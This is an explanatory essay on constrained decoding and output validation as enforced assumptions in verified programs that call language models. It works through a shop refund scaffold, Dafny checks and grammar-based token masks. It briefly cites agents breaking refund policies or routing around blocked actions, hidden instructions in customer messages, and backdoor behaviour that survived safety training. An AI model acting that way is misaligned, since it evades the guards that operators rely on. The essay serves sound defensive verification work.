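# Constrained Decoding and Output Validation as Enforced Assumptions about a Language Model

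## What a program assumes about a model's answer, and how a check replaces the assumption

Constrained decoding and output validation both ensure that a language model's answer meets a formal condition before other software acts on it. In constrained decoding, code removes, at each step of generation, the continuations that would break the condition. In output validation, code tests the finished answer and rejects it if it fails. Most programmers know these techniques as a convenience, because a program that expects a date or a database key will crash on a paragraph of prose. They are also useful in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified on every possible run, not only on the runs somebody tested. A proof about a program that calls a language model usually needs a premise about what the call returns. In practice nobody can prove such a premise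 about the model itself, but code around the model can make it true.

### Tokens, sampling and the scaffold

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The loop stops when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token. *BEAVER* (2025), a work on computing guarantees for model outputs, treats the tokens up to that point as the completed response. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same loop with a cap on its length and splits each step into predicting the probabilities and drawing a token according to them. Only the prediction uses the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that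 nobody can read like a program. Ordinary code draws the token, and a programmer can change that code.

A language model only produces text. The scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model, reads its answers and acts on them. When a shop's chat assistant pays out a refund, the model writes some text, and the scaffold parses it and calls the payment service.

An invented example will serve from here on. A customer of an online shop has two orders, A17, worth 4,000 cents, and B02, worth 12,500 cents. The scaffold sends the customer's message and the order list to a model, with instructions to answer in one of three forms:

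- `refund(order, amount)`, with the amount in whole cents;
- `escalate(reason)`, where the reason is `damaged`, `missing`, `disputed` or `other`;
- `close`.

The shop requires a property, Q, that whenever the scaffold pays an amount on an order, the customer owns that order and the amount is at most the order's value. If amounts start at one cent and there is only one way to write each answer, 4,000 answers refund something on A17 without violating Q, 12,500 do so on B02, four escalate and one closes the case, for a total of 16,505 acceptable answers. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cap of 20 tokens can in principle return any of 10^100 full-length sequences, as well as shorter ones.

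### Proofs that hold if the surroundings behave

A proof that a component works usually depends on assumptions about its environment. A proof about a sorting routine, for example, assumes that memory returns what the routine wrote there. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes these assumptions explicit by stating what the component guarantees if its environment behaves as assumed. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the usual set-theoretic form. A contract has assumptions A and guarantees G, each a set of behaviours, and a component satisfies the contract if every behaviour it can produce is either in G or outside A. In the paper's example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that an agent (a model together with the tools it can call) issues refunds only within the authorised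 limit. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a protocol for checking AI-generated artifacts against the original request, applies the condition at each time step, so the guaranteed property must hold at step t if the assumption has held at every step up to t.

Xiao and colleagues treat the agent as the component. To prove something about the scaffold, we have to treat the scaffold as the component instead, and the model as part of its environment, along with the network and the payment service. A premise such as "the answer is one of the 16,505" is then an environment assumption, a condition on something outside the program that the correctness proof relies on but does not establish.

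The words "or outside A" in the definition are dangerous because the contract permits any behavior once the environment leaves A. For example, a scaffold might pay whatever amount it finds in the model's answer, under a contract that assumes the answer is always acceptable. The scaffold satisfies this contract, and the proof contains no error. But if the model returns `refund(B02, 125000)`, with one zero too many, the shop loses 112,500 cents more than the order was worth.

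### Why the premise cannot come from the weights

It would be best to prove the premise itself, as one proves a theorem about a sorting routine. A minor obstacle is that the softmax, the function that usually produces the probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, rounding aside. Under plain sampling, every string within the length limit therefore has some chance of appearing, so "this model never answers `refund(A17, 9000)`" is false of every such model, however well trained. Settings that discard improbable tokens remove this obstacle, but a larger one remains, because the prover must reason about billions of parameters for every prompt a customer could write. Banerjee and colleagues call full verification of a program with such a component computationally intractable. They add that any guarantee has to survive fine-tuning, which changes the parameters, and a theorem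 about the old parameters would not cover the new ones.

Some methods, including *BEAVER*, compute rigorous bounds on how often a model's output breaks a requirement, which is a weaker result than proving that it never does. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes these bounds as holding under specified input distributions, but the messages of a customer who is trying to extract money don't follow a specified distribution. Even when a bound of 0.1 percent holds, it allows for a thousand bad refunds in a million conversations.

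Moon and Varshney go further and argue that no method applied to the model itself can guarantee its behaviour in all cases. They cite models that kept planted hidden behaviour through standard safety training, and written chains of reasoning that did not reflect the computation behind the answer. These findings count against particular methods but do not show that large networks can never be verified. For someone writing a scaffold, it is enough that the premise is currently unproved. It is also often false. Banerjee and colleagues cite a finding that unconstrained agents broke policies such as refund eligibility in 68 to 76 percent of interactions.

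Verifiers therefore fall back on the arbitrary-output model, the worst-case assumption that a model call may return any string. Verification tools had a "havoc" operation for this purpose before language models existed. It gives a variable an unknown value, so whatever the tool proves afterwards holds for all values. Moon and Varshney declare the language model as a procedure with no body, so the verifier must account for every value of the declared return type. They used this method to verify PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, and proved among other things that it permits file reads only inside a configured workspace and tool calls only from an approved list. Shashank translates the scaffold's decision logic into a circuit and represents the model's proposal as an input wire that can take any value.

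This pessimistic treatment keeps the proof simple. A typing slip, a hallucinated order number and an instruction that an attacker hid in the customer's message are all just strings, so the proof doesn't depend on why the model produced them. By contrast, *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which also checks an agent's actions before they run, assumes a buggy or hallucinating agent and excludes a malicious one that games the check. In Moon and Varshney's version of the pessimistic treatment, the procedure returns an arbitrary *typed action* rather than an arbitrary string, so they have to trust the code that parses the model's raw text to deliver only typed actions. If the proof starts from strings, it also covers that parser.

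### From an assumption to a branch

Call the model's answer y, and let F(y) be the condition that the rest of the program needs. In the example, F(y) holds if y is one of the 16,505 acceptable answers. Let S be the code that acts on the answer. The program that most people write first, whether or not they write the middle step down, is

```
y := model(x); assume F(y); S
```

and its rival is

```
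y := model(x); if F(y) then S else H
```

where H is the fallback, the action taken when no acceptable output was obtained.

A calculus for comparing the two has existed since the 1970s. Edsger Dijkstra's paper *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* dealt with programs whose starting state does not determine what they will do or what state they will end in. A program that calls a language model is one of these. The central notion of the calculus is the weakest precondition, written wp(S, Q), which is the condition that holds exactly when running S is certain to end with Q true. Each kind of statement has a rule for computing its weakest precondition.

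For the model call, the arbitrary-output model gives the rule. To be certain of some condition R after `y := model(x)`, one needs R to hold for every string y, because any of them may come back. For `assume F(y)`, one needs R only where F(y) holds, because the verifier drops all other runs from consideration. Put together, the first program establishes Q if

```
for every y:  F(y) implies wp(S, Q)
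```

This theorem is true of a program that excludes every run in which the model's answer violates F. The deployed scaffold can still produce those runs, so applying the theorem to it requires the further premise that model(x) satisfies F for every x, which nobody can prove.

An `if` drops nothing. Whichever branch the program takes must end in Q, so the second program establishes Q exactly when

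```
for every y:  (F(y) implies wp(S, Q))  and  (not F(y) implies wp(H, Q))
```

The model no longer appears in the formula. The first half is identical to the first program's entire proof obligation, so a programmer who has already proved S correct under the assumption can reuse that proof. The only extra work is a proof about H, and H is usually a few lines long.

"Exactly when" refers to the arbitrary-output model. If a single string y makes the formula false, some permitted run violates Q. A real language model might never produce that string, so a scaffold that the verifier rejects could still run for years without harm.

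In the refund example, S pays if the answer is a refund, opens a ticket if it is an escalation, and otherwise ends the conversation. Suppose F(y) holds. If y is `refund(o, a)`, then the customer owns o and a is at most the value of o. S pays exactly a on o, so Q holds. In the other two cases S pays nothing, so Q holds too. If F(y) fails, for example because y is `refund(A17, 12500)`, names an order C99, or is a paragraph of apology, H opens a ticket for a human and pays nothing, so Q still holds. The argument doesn't depend on the prompt or the model's training, so it remains valid if the vendor changes the model.

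A validator is code that evaluates F on the finished answer. Token masks restrict which tokens the model can choose at each step, and are meant to make F(y) true during generation. Guarded model calls combine a validator with a fallback that has been proved correct. Both are meant to change the formula in the same way.

Shashank's study of a returns assistant measures the difference between the two programs. It calls a rule *enforced* if it holds whatever the model proposes, *delegated* if it holds only when the model's proposals comply, and *broken* if it fails even then. The assistant had seven tools and nine checkable rules. With a plain loop that runs whatever the model proposes, all nine rules were delegated, and the solver's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the first turn. A guarded scaffold of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine. The ninth was part of a contradiction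 that Shashank had deliberately put in the rules.

Three Claude models then played the assistant for 82 turns in six scenarios, and the guard blocked no proposals. A tester who saw only those conversations would have had little reason to ask for a refund guard. Shashank also planted eight one-line bugs in the guarded scaffold. Six of them had no visible effect while the model followed the rules, but became exploitable once it stopped. Eighty-two turns on a home-made assistant is too small a sample to estimate how often models misbehave. The eight enforced rules do not depend on the sample, because they come from a proof over all proposals.

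### `assume`, `assert` and `expect` in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes conditions next to the code, the verifier tries to prove them, and a compiler turns the program into an ordinary executable. The Dafny reference manual describes three statements that look almost the same but differ in whether they assume a condition or check it.

| Statement | At verification | When the program runs |
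|---|---|---|
| `assert F(y)` | the verifier must prove F(y), and may then use it | nothing happens; the compiler ignores the statement |
| `assume F(y)` | the verifier uses F(y) without proof and issues a warning | nothing tests F(y) |
| `expect F(y)` | the verifier uses F(y) without proof | the program tests F(y) and halts if it is false |
| `if F(y) {S} else {H}` | the verifier proves S using F(y), and H using its negation | the program tests F(y) and runs S or H |

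The verifier correctly rejects `assert F(y)` directly after a model call for any useful F, because not every string satisfies F. The manual presents `assume` as a placeholder for a proof that the programmer will supply later, when changing the word to `assert`, and the warning is a reminder to do so. For a language model's answer, that proof never arrives. The programmer can leave the `assume` in place permanently, and even silence the warning by adding `{:axiom}` and accepting responsibility for the claim, or can replace it with a runtime check.

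`expect` is checked at run time, and is equivalent to the second program above with "halt" in place of H. The manual illustrates it with an external routine, `Random(n)`, which should return a natural number below n. Dafny has no access to the routine's code. If the programmer just declares that the result is less than n, callers will rely on the declaration without anything testing it, so the declaration works as an `assume`. The manual instead uses a wrapper that calls the routine, applies `expect r < n`, and only then guarantees the bound to its own callers. If the external routine is a language model instead of a random-number generator, the wrapper is a validator.

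The manual also points out two problems with its own example. First, the declared return type is "natural number", but nothing checks that the foreign code does not return a negative one, so the type is itself an unchecked assumption. The manual advises declaring a plain integer and testing `0 <= r` as well. A scaffold makes the same kind of assumption when it declares that a model call returns a refund object but does not check the result. Second, n must be positive, since no natural number is less than zero.

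An `assert` placed after an `expect` of the same condition succeeds trivially, because the verifier treats `expect` like `assume`. A programmer who meant to have the condition proved learns nothing from that success.

### Six conditions

With the branch in place, F becomes an enforced assumption. Code makes F true on every run where S acts, so the proof no longer depends on the model's behaviour. This holds only under six conditions, which the later sections test against actual mechanisms.

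1. F must be computable from the answer and from data that the scaffold has. *BEAVER* requires as much of any requirement it handles, which has to be a deterministic, decidable function of the complete response. Dafny rejects an `expect` whose condition mentions "ghost" values, which exist only for the proof, since there would be nothing to test at run time. "The amount is at most 4,000" passes. "The customer really did receive a broken kettle" does not, and Moon and Varshney exclude properties such as truthfulness from their method for a similar reason: they depend on what the text means.

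2. Every output must go through the check before anything acts on it. If the shop also has a nightly job that reads old transcripts and pays refunds it finds there, the branch in the chat scaffold protects nothing on that route. Moon and Varshney name this premise effect exclusivity: each external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. A subtler leak appears in *Look Before You Leap*, where a verifier may abstain on a command it cannot judge and let it through. In terms of the rule, abstaining counts as F(y) being true, so S has to preserve Q for those answers as well.

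3. The failure branch must also meet Q. Halting meets it in the example, since a stopped program pays nothing. Suppose, however, that the scaffold marks an order as refunded before it calls the model, and that the shop also requires its books to match its payments. Halting then leaves a false entry behind, and the proof for H fails where the proof for S went through.

4. The value checked has to be the value used. A validator might read `4000.00` as four thousand cents while the payment library reads it as four thousand dollars. The data behind F can move as well: if a colleague refunds half of A17 by hand after the check and before the payment, the limit that the validator applied is out of date. *Look Before You Leap* states its own version of this condition as an assumption of a faithful executor, and gives the name silent failure to an action that takes effect with a result other than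 the intended one.

5. The checking code must implement F. The proof speaks of a mathematical condition, and what runs is a regular expression, a comparison or a library call. Moon and Varshney narrow the gap by compiling the running program from the verified source, which leaves the Dafny verifier and compiler to be trusted. Shashank's circuit is a translation of the Python that actually runs, and the evidence that the two agree is a comparison on 6,000 random turns. That is good evidence, but it is a test.

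6. F must be strong enough for the proof. Let a lazier condition accept any refund of up to 12,500 cents on either order. It lets `refund(A17, 12500)` through, S pays it, and Q fails.

In the last case the proof fails because "F(y) implies wp(S, Q)" is false, so the verifier catches the error. It will not catch the error if Q is equally loose. The shop's rule in plain English said that no refund may exceed the value of *an* order the customer owns, and a refund of 12,500 cents on A17 does not exceed the value of B02. If a programmer formalised the sentence that way, the proof would succeed and the shop would lose 8,500 cents on the first such answer. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with external checks, notes that a deterministic gate passes any error its predicate does not express. Shashank distinguishes conformance to a formal reading, which machines can decide, from fidelity, whether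 the reading means what the prose means, for which there is no decision procedure. A tool can at most produce a concrete case, such as 12,500 cents on A17, and ask whoever wrote the rule whether it was intended.

### Safety and getting the job done

Q forbids certain payments but doesn't require any. A scaffold that sends every message to H, whatever the model outputs, satisfies Q on every run, even though no customer ever gets an automatic refund. In verification, Q is called a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a definite point, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation. A monitor can therefore enforce Q by stopping the run just before that point, a result that Xiao and colleagues take from earlier work on security monitors. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually receives a refund" is a different kind of property. No unfinished run has violated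 it, since the refund may still come, and blocking actions can't cause a refund to be paid.

A system with a safety guarantee can therefore still fail many of its tasks. Banerjee and colleagues observe that a guarded model call which always ends in its fallback meets its contract but is practically no better than the fallback alone. In their tests on the airline domain of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, their system broke none of the formal constraints but passed 52.6 percent of the tasks. They report that this still beat a rival constrained system running on a much stronger model, which is evidence against the idea that enforcement has to reduce performance.

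*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a bleaker result. It measures enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without violating the safety property. In one study on the related benchmark τ-Bench, blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions left this rate below 5 percent in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. The blocking was also incomplete, so the figure does not show how a check that meets all six conditions would affect the safe success rate.

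The choice of H affects completion a good deal, but it need not affect the proof, because any fallback that pays nothing preserves Q. H can drop the conversation, hand it to a human, or tell the model what was wrong with `refund(A17, 12500)` and ask again, provided that the new answer goes through the same check. *Look Before You Leap* counts a refused action as a clean failure because nothing has happened yet and the agent can still repair the call. If a customer has a valid claim on A17 but the model's refund amount has one digit too many, dropping the conversation leaves the customer with nothing, while the other two fallbacks may still get them the 4,000 cents.

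## Masking tokens so that only grammatical output can appear

A validator can act on `refund(A17, 12500)` only after the model has finished writing it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, in the ordinary code that draws each token. Before each draw, this code masks every token that would make a permitted answer impossible. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, masking prevents the decoder from emitting a bad continuation, while prompting and fine-tuning only make one less probable.

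### Grammars and the machines that recognise them

To delete the right tokens, the code needs an exact description of the permitted answers. The usual description is a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates a set of strings. This set is the grammar's language, and its members are sentences. If order codes have one capital letter and two digits, and amounts run from 1 to 99,999, a grammar for the refund example needs four rules:

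```
answer  →  refund(order, amount)  |  escalate(reason)  |  close
order   →  a capital letter, then two digits
amount  →  a digit from 1 to 9, then up to four more digits
reason  →  damaged  |  missing  |  disputed  |  other
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives.

This language is regular, so a finite automaton can recognise it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, reads a string one character at a time, moves to a new state after each character, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A few dozen states are enough here. After `refund(A17, 40`, the state records that the amount has two digits so far, but not which digits they are or which order the model named.

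A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check that every opening bracket in a JSON file has its partner, because it must keep track of the brackets still open and nesting can be arbitrarily deep. A pushdown automaton tracks them with a stack, adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. Pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages, which cover most of the syntax of programming languages.

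### The decoding loop

An engine, in this field, is the software that computes token masks from a grammar. With an engine in place, the generation loop looks like this:

```
text := ""
repeat
    p := model(prompt, text)        a probability for every token
    M := mask(text)                 the tokens allowed here
    set p(v) to 0 for every token v outside M
    divide the remaining probabilities by their sum
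    draw a token v
    if v is the end-of-sequence token, return text
    text := text + v
```

Real engines keep a parser state, made up of the automaton's current state and its stack if it has one. They update this state after each new token, so they don't have to reread the whole text at every step.

Suppose the text so far is `refund(A17, 4000` and the model gives 60 percent to `)`, 30 percent to a decimal point and 10 percent to another `0`. The grammar has no decimal points, so the engine removes that token. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum raises `)` to about 86 percent and `0` to about 14 percent. Over many steps, this rescaling shifts the relative probabilities of whole answers, which affects their quality but not whether they fit the grammar.

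The mask itself rests on the idea of a viable prefix, a partial output that can still grow into a sentence. For a language L, the definition has two clauses:

```
an ordinary token v is in M   if and only if  text + v + w is in L for some string w
the end-of-sequence token is in M   if and only if  text is in L
```

So `refund(A17, 4` is a viable prefix, but `refund(A17, 0` is not, because no amount begins with zero. After `close`, the only token allowed is the one that ends the output. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (Hua, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition in terms of bytes.

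### Soundness

A mask is sound if every completed output is in the permitted set. The proof is by induction on the number of draws. The text starts empty, and the empty text is a viable prefix as long as the grammar has at least one sentence. If the text is a viable prefix and the loop draws an ordinary token from M, the longer text is also a viable prefix by the first clause of the definition. The loop returns only after it draws the end-of-sequence token, and by the second clause that token is in M only when the text is a sentence, so every returned text is in L. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves the theorem along these lines.

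The second clause alone would be enough for soundness. The induction also shows that the loop never gets stuck. A viable prefix either is already a sentence, in which case the output may end, or has some next character that leads towards one. If the vocabulary contains every individual character as a token, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) assumes, then M contains at least the token for that next character. An engine that only approximates the mask can get stuck and still be sound.

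The probabilities p play no part in the proof. The weights, the prompt, the sampling temperature and an attacker's text in the customer's message all influence which allowed token the loop draws, but the argument holds for every allowed token. For the verifier, the model call can now return any sentence of L instead of any string, so the proof obligation for S shrinks to

```
for every y in L:  wp(S, Q)
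```

The theorem covers only completed outputs. If the loop reaches its token limit first, the scaffold receives a partial text, and the induction shows only that this text could have become a sentence. For example, generation might stop at `refund(A17, 40` when the full call would have been `refund(A17, 4000)`. A parser that supplies the missing bracket would then refund 40 cents instead of 4,000. The scaffold must therefore check why generation stopped and send every cut-off answer to the fallback H, which must preserve Q as before.

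### Completeness, and masks that miss in either direction

A mask is complete if it leaves every permitted output reachable. The exact mask is complete because every initial piece of a sentence is a viable prefix. Whichever way the vocabulary allows a sentence to be split into tokens, M therefore contains each token at the step where it is needed.

A faulty mask can allow a token after which no sentence can be completed, or block a token that a legitimate answer needs. Suppose a faulty engine never allowed `B` as the first letter of an order code. This would not endanger Q, since every answer would still come from L. But a model about to write `refund(B02, 12500)` would have to pick another letter after `refund(`, and might well refund A17 instead. The answer would be well-formed but refund the wrong order, and no error would appear.

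Researchers have reported both faults in SynCode, an open-source engine. To save time, SynCode considers only the first two grammar symbols that a token could contain. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* that this lets some invalid tokens through. Park and colleagues found that SynCode deleted a valid token on their Go grammar with all three tokenisers they tried, and they suspect that its limited lookahead is the cause. They call this a soundness bug, but in the terms used here it is a failure of completeness.

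### Two grammars for one language

Alpay and Senturk prove that if two grammars generate the same language, their exact masks agree after every prefix, so choosing one grammar over the other does not affect what the model can produce. The proof takes one line because the mask is defined in terms of the language L, not the rules that generate it.

Two grammars that describe the same strings can require different amounts of computation. For example, one grammar might build all strings of the letters a and b by adding a letter in front of a shorter string, while another joins two shorter strings. The exact mask is trivial in both cases, since every a and b is always legal. With the first grammar, an engine needs a constant amount of work per character. With the second, there are many ways to split a string in two, and an engine that records them all adds t(t − 1)/2 alternatives at character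 t, or 4,950 at the hundredth character.

A programmer can therefore rewrite a slow grammar and keep the correctness proof, provided both versions define the same language. A program can check this for regular grammars, but no algorithm can decide it in every case for context-free grammars, so the programmer must separately show that the rewrite preserves the language. The theorem does not cover engines that compute approximate masks, which may well change with the wording of the rules.

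### Tokens that do not fit the grammar

Computing the mask is awkward because tokenisers and grammars divide text in different places. For example, a vocabulary might contain the token `00)`. After `refund(A17, 40`, this token finishes the amount and closes the call. After `refund(A17, 4000`, the engine must mask it, because the amount would have six digits, which the grammar forbids. Another token, `, 1`, would cover both the separator and the first digit of the amount, and other tokens can end partway through an order code. The same amount can also be split in several ways, such as `4000`, `40` and `00`, or four single digits, and the exact mask allows all of them.

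For regular languages, Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, solve the problem by adding a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. It reads each token and writes the token's characters, turning `00)` into `0`, `0` and `)`. When these characters are fed to the grammar's automaton, the two machines together behave like one automaton that reads tokens directly. The mask in each state consists of the tokens whose arrows lead to a state from which acceptance is still possible.

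Parsing with a context-free grammar is done in two stages in practice. A lexer first groups characters into terminals, the symbols in which the grammar's rules are written, such as numbers and keywords. A parser then checks the order of the terminals. This complicates masking because a single token may complete several terminals and leave another unfinished.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with two terminals. B is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and C is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar requires them to alternate, beginning with B, and the vocabulary is `a`, `b`, `c`, `ab`, `ac` and `aba`. At the start, the token `aba` is legal because it completes a B and begins a second terminal that can still become the required C. If the next token is `b`, the lexer has still completed only one terminal, a B, so a check on completed terminals finds nothing wrong. But the text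 is now `abab`, its second terminal can only be another B, and no continuation will satisfy the grammar. An exact engine therefore has to check which terminals the unfinished characters can still become.

GreatGramma, Park and colleagues' engine, computes part of the answer to that question before generation. It builds a table that lists, for each pair of a lexer state and a token, every sequence of terminals that could result, including the possible endings of the unfinished terminal. It then checks these sequences against the parser. Some are acceptable whatever the parser's stack contains, and the engine stores the corresponding tokens in advance. When acceptability depends on the stack, the engine runs the parser during generation.

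Li and colleagues remove this remaining work. They prove that, for any token, the combinations of lexer state and stack that accept it form a regular language. A single finite automaton, built beforehand, can therefore read the stack as a string and classify it for all tokens at once. During generation, the engine reads the stack once and looks up a finished mask. The method requires a deterministic grammar, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once. Most programming languages and JSON formats qualify.

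Both methods depend on how the lexer splits text into terminals. GreatGramma's lexer always takes the longest terminal that fits and looks one character ahead. In Java, such a lexer reads the two brackets that close a nested generic type, `>>`, as the right-shift operator, so an engine built on it rejects some legal Java. *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) instead uses an incremental parser that extends Tree-sitter, a parsing library made for live editing of source code. The parser keeps several hypotheses about the unfinished text, each with its own parser state. The engine provisionally parses each candidate token, allows it if at least one hypothesis survives, and then restores the earlier state. This also handles Python, where indentation is part of the syntax. Bouayad claims soundness and completeness for everything Tree-sitter can specify, under standard assumptions about the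 grammar.

### What masking costs

Park et al. and Li et al. both timed engines on a simplified Java grammar with the Llama 3 tokeniser, which has about 128,000 tokens. They used different machines, so the 2025 and 2026 times are only roughly comparable.

| Engine | Year of test | Preparation | Time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2025 | 2.5 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| SynCode | 2025 | 38 minutes | 49 milliseconds |
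| GreatGramma | 2025 | 2.8 minutes | 25 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 2026 | – | 21 milliseconds |
| LLGuidance | 2026 | – | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Parser Stack Classification | 2026 | 7.8 minutes | 0.0024 milliseconds |

Park and colleagues report that GreatGramma's preparation is 17.71 times faster than SynCode's, on average across three programming languages and three tokenisers. That figure compares it only with SynCode. Outlines prepares about 30 times faster than GreatGramma, but then needs several seconds for every token.

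Parser Stack Classification, the method of Li and colleagues, computed masks 300 to 700 times faster than LLGuidance, the next fastest engine, on programming languages, and about 30 times faster on JSON formats. The test used 1,000 programs in each of Java, Go and SQL and 1,000 JSON formats, on a single processor thread. Every engine received the same known text, so all of them computed masks for the same positions. Parser Stack Classification must first preprocess each grammar, which took between half a minute and a minute for a JSON format but up to 1.3 hours and 255 gibibytes of memory for SQL. One provider could do this work and share the results with everybody who uses the same model and grammar.

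Making the mask 700 times faster speeds up generation by much less, because running the model also takes time. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, Asadulaev (2026) measured 7 to 15 milliseconds for one run of a small model on a laptop, so removing 1.4 milliseconds would save roughly a tenth of the time. Li and colleagues chose very small models for their throughput tests because the overhead is most visible there. They report that the gap narrows as the model grows and widens when a server handles many requests at once.

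A grammar can save time when it allows only one continuation. After `refund(A17`, for example, the only legal continuation is a comma and a space. Asadulaev's engine writes such forced text without a separate run of the model. It wrote 31 percent of the tokens this way in six tasks that extracted JSON records from text. The engine splits forced text the way the tokeniser would, because the model was trained only on that split.

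Speed matters indirectly for a correctness proof, because engine builders may resort to approximations like SynCode's when an exact mask takes too long to compute. The refund grammar is so small that they have no reason to approximate.

### Changing the grammar while the model writes

A fixed grammar doesn't suit every task. When a model writing a program declares a variable called `total`, later expressions may use that name, but a grammar written beforehand could not include it. The simple solution is to add a rule and parse the whole text again under the new grammar, which takes longer as the text grows.

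Hua and colleagues avoid the second parse with an engine, GramDelta, that records where in the text the parser was waiting for each kind of symbol. A new rule for expressions can change the parse only where the parser was waiting for an expression, so the engine starts from those positions and computes only the consequences of the new rule. They prove that this produces the same parser state as a full second parse. In tests with four model configurations, the median update was 10.7 to 11.5 times faster than with the best method that parses again.

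GramDelta can add rules but not remove them. Adding a rule can only enlarge the language, so a viable prefix remains viable and the soundness proof still holds. However, the proof guarantees only that the finished answer is a sentence of the last grammar, not necessarily of the first. A proof about S must therefore cover everything the additions could introduce. Removing a rule would cause a bigger problem because it could leave the existing text with no legal continuation.

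### Dead ends, loops and cut-off answers

The text `abab` in the example from Park and colleagues is a dead end. No sentence in the grammar begins with it, so the exact mask after it allows no token, not even end-of-sequence. An exact engine never reaches this text, but an inexact one that does must report failure, which the scaffold can pass to H. If the engine instead lets the model continue without a mask, it loses soundness.

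Generation can loop even when the mask is exact. If the shop replaces the four escalation reasons with free text of any length, every letter is legal after `escalate(`. The closing bracket is legal too, but nothing ever forces the model to write it. JSON has the same weakness because it permits any amount of white space between symbols and lists nested to any depth. A run that never ends satisfies the soundness theorem, because it never returns anything. Raising the token limit may not fix this. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) observes that ordinary masks don't measure how far the text is from completion, so the extra tokens may just go into more nesting.

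With a token limit, the loop becomes a truncated answer. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) tested two older models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, on 100 tasks that asked for a JSON record, and capped each answer at 1.1 times the length of the reference solution. Without a mask, 1 to 2 percent of the answers were valid JSON. With Outlines, SynCode or XGrammar, another open-source engine, the share was between 1 and 36 percent, depending on the engine, the model and the search method. The models used up their tokens on white space for readability and ran out before the closing brackets, though every truncated text could have been a legal prefix. Asking for compact output in the prompt hardly helped. The limit was deliberately harsh, as earlier work on these tasks allowed about six times the average reference length.

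### Masks that count the remaining tokens

The remedy is to let the mask take the limit into account. For each parser state s, let d(s) be the smallest number of tokens that completes a sentence from there. For a finite automaton, a shortest-path search computes this table in advance. If K tokens remain, not counting the end-of-sequence token, the budget-aware mask applies the rule

```
allow v  if and only if  d(state after v) ≤ K − 1
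```

and allows the end of the output, as before, only after a sentence.

Suppose d(s) ≤ K at some step. If d(s) is positive, the first token of a shortest completion lowers it by one, so the rule allows at least one token. After any allowed token, the inequality still holds with K − 1 in place of K. When no tokens remain, d(s) must be zero, which means the text is a sentence. So if any sentence fits within the limit, every run ends with a sentence. The rule is also as permissive as possible, because it forbids only tokens after which the text can't be completed within the limit. Asadulaev proves both results and reports that, under tight limits, 90 of 90 outputs were valid with the rule and 3 of 90 without it.

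For context-free grammars the stack can grow without bound, so no finite table covers every case. Kato and Tarashima handle only LL(1) grammars, a simple class that includes JSON, and estimate the distance from the symbols still on the stack. Collura and colleagues handle context-free grammars in general but analyse stacks only up to a fixed height. Their method is sound because its estimate never falls below the true distance, so the text always has enough tokens left to finish. It is incomplete because an estimate that is too high can forbid a sentence that would have fitted. A cruder alternative is to reserve a fixed number of tokens for closing brackets. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which covers models that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, found that such reserves cut content, while checking against the actual remaining budget completed every graph.

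A complete answer can still be a poor one. In Kato and Tarashima's test, their budget-aware method always produced valid JSON. But when the model took the most probable allowed token at each step, only 2 percent of outputs from Llama 2 and 21 percent from Gemma 2 matched the reference. A tree search that tried many continuations before fixing each token raised these figures to 41 and 58 percent, but took 11 to 20 times as long.

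The refund example shows how a budget can damage an answer. Suppose the shop sets a limit of ten tokens, and the vocabulary has `refund(` as one token but splits everything after it into single characters. The opening, the order code, the separator and the closing bracket use seven tokens, which leaves three digits for the amount. A model that would otherwise write `refund(A17, 4000)` reaches `refund(A17, 400`, and the budget-aware mask then allows only the closing bracket. The customer receives 400 cents instead of 4,000. With the ordinary mask, generation would have stopped at `refund(A17, 4000`, the scaffold would have detected the missing bracket, and a human would have dealt with the case. Q holds both times, but the scaffold can detect the problem only when the bracket is missing. A budget-aware mask is safer when the limit is generous and the rule rarely takes effect.

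### The refund answers that remain

The shop doesn't need the budget rule with the original limit of 20 tokens. The longest sentences of its grammar, such as `refund(A17, 99999)` and `escalate(disputed)`, have 18 characters. Every token adds at least one character, so the loop draws the end-of-sequence token by the nineteenth draw. With an exact mask, every call therefore returns a complete sentence.

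The grammar admits 26 × 100 = 2,600 order codes and 99,999 amounts, four escalations and `close`:

```
2,600 × 99,999 + 5 = 259,997,405 answers
```

Without the mask, the model could produce 10^100 different full-length token sequences, plus all the shorter ones. With the mask, it can't produce the paragraph of apology, and the scaffold's parser will never receive an answer it can't parse.

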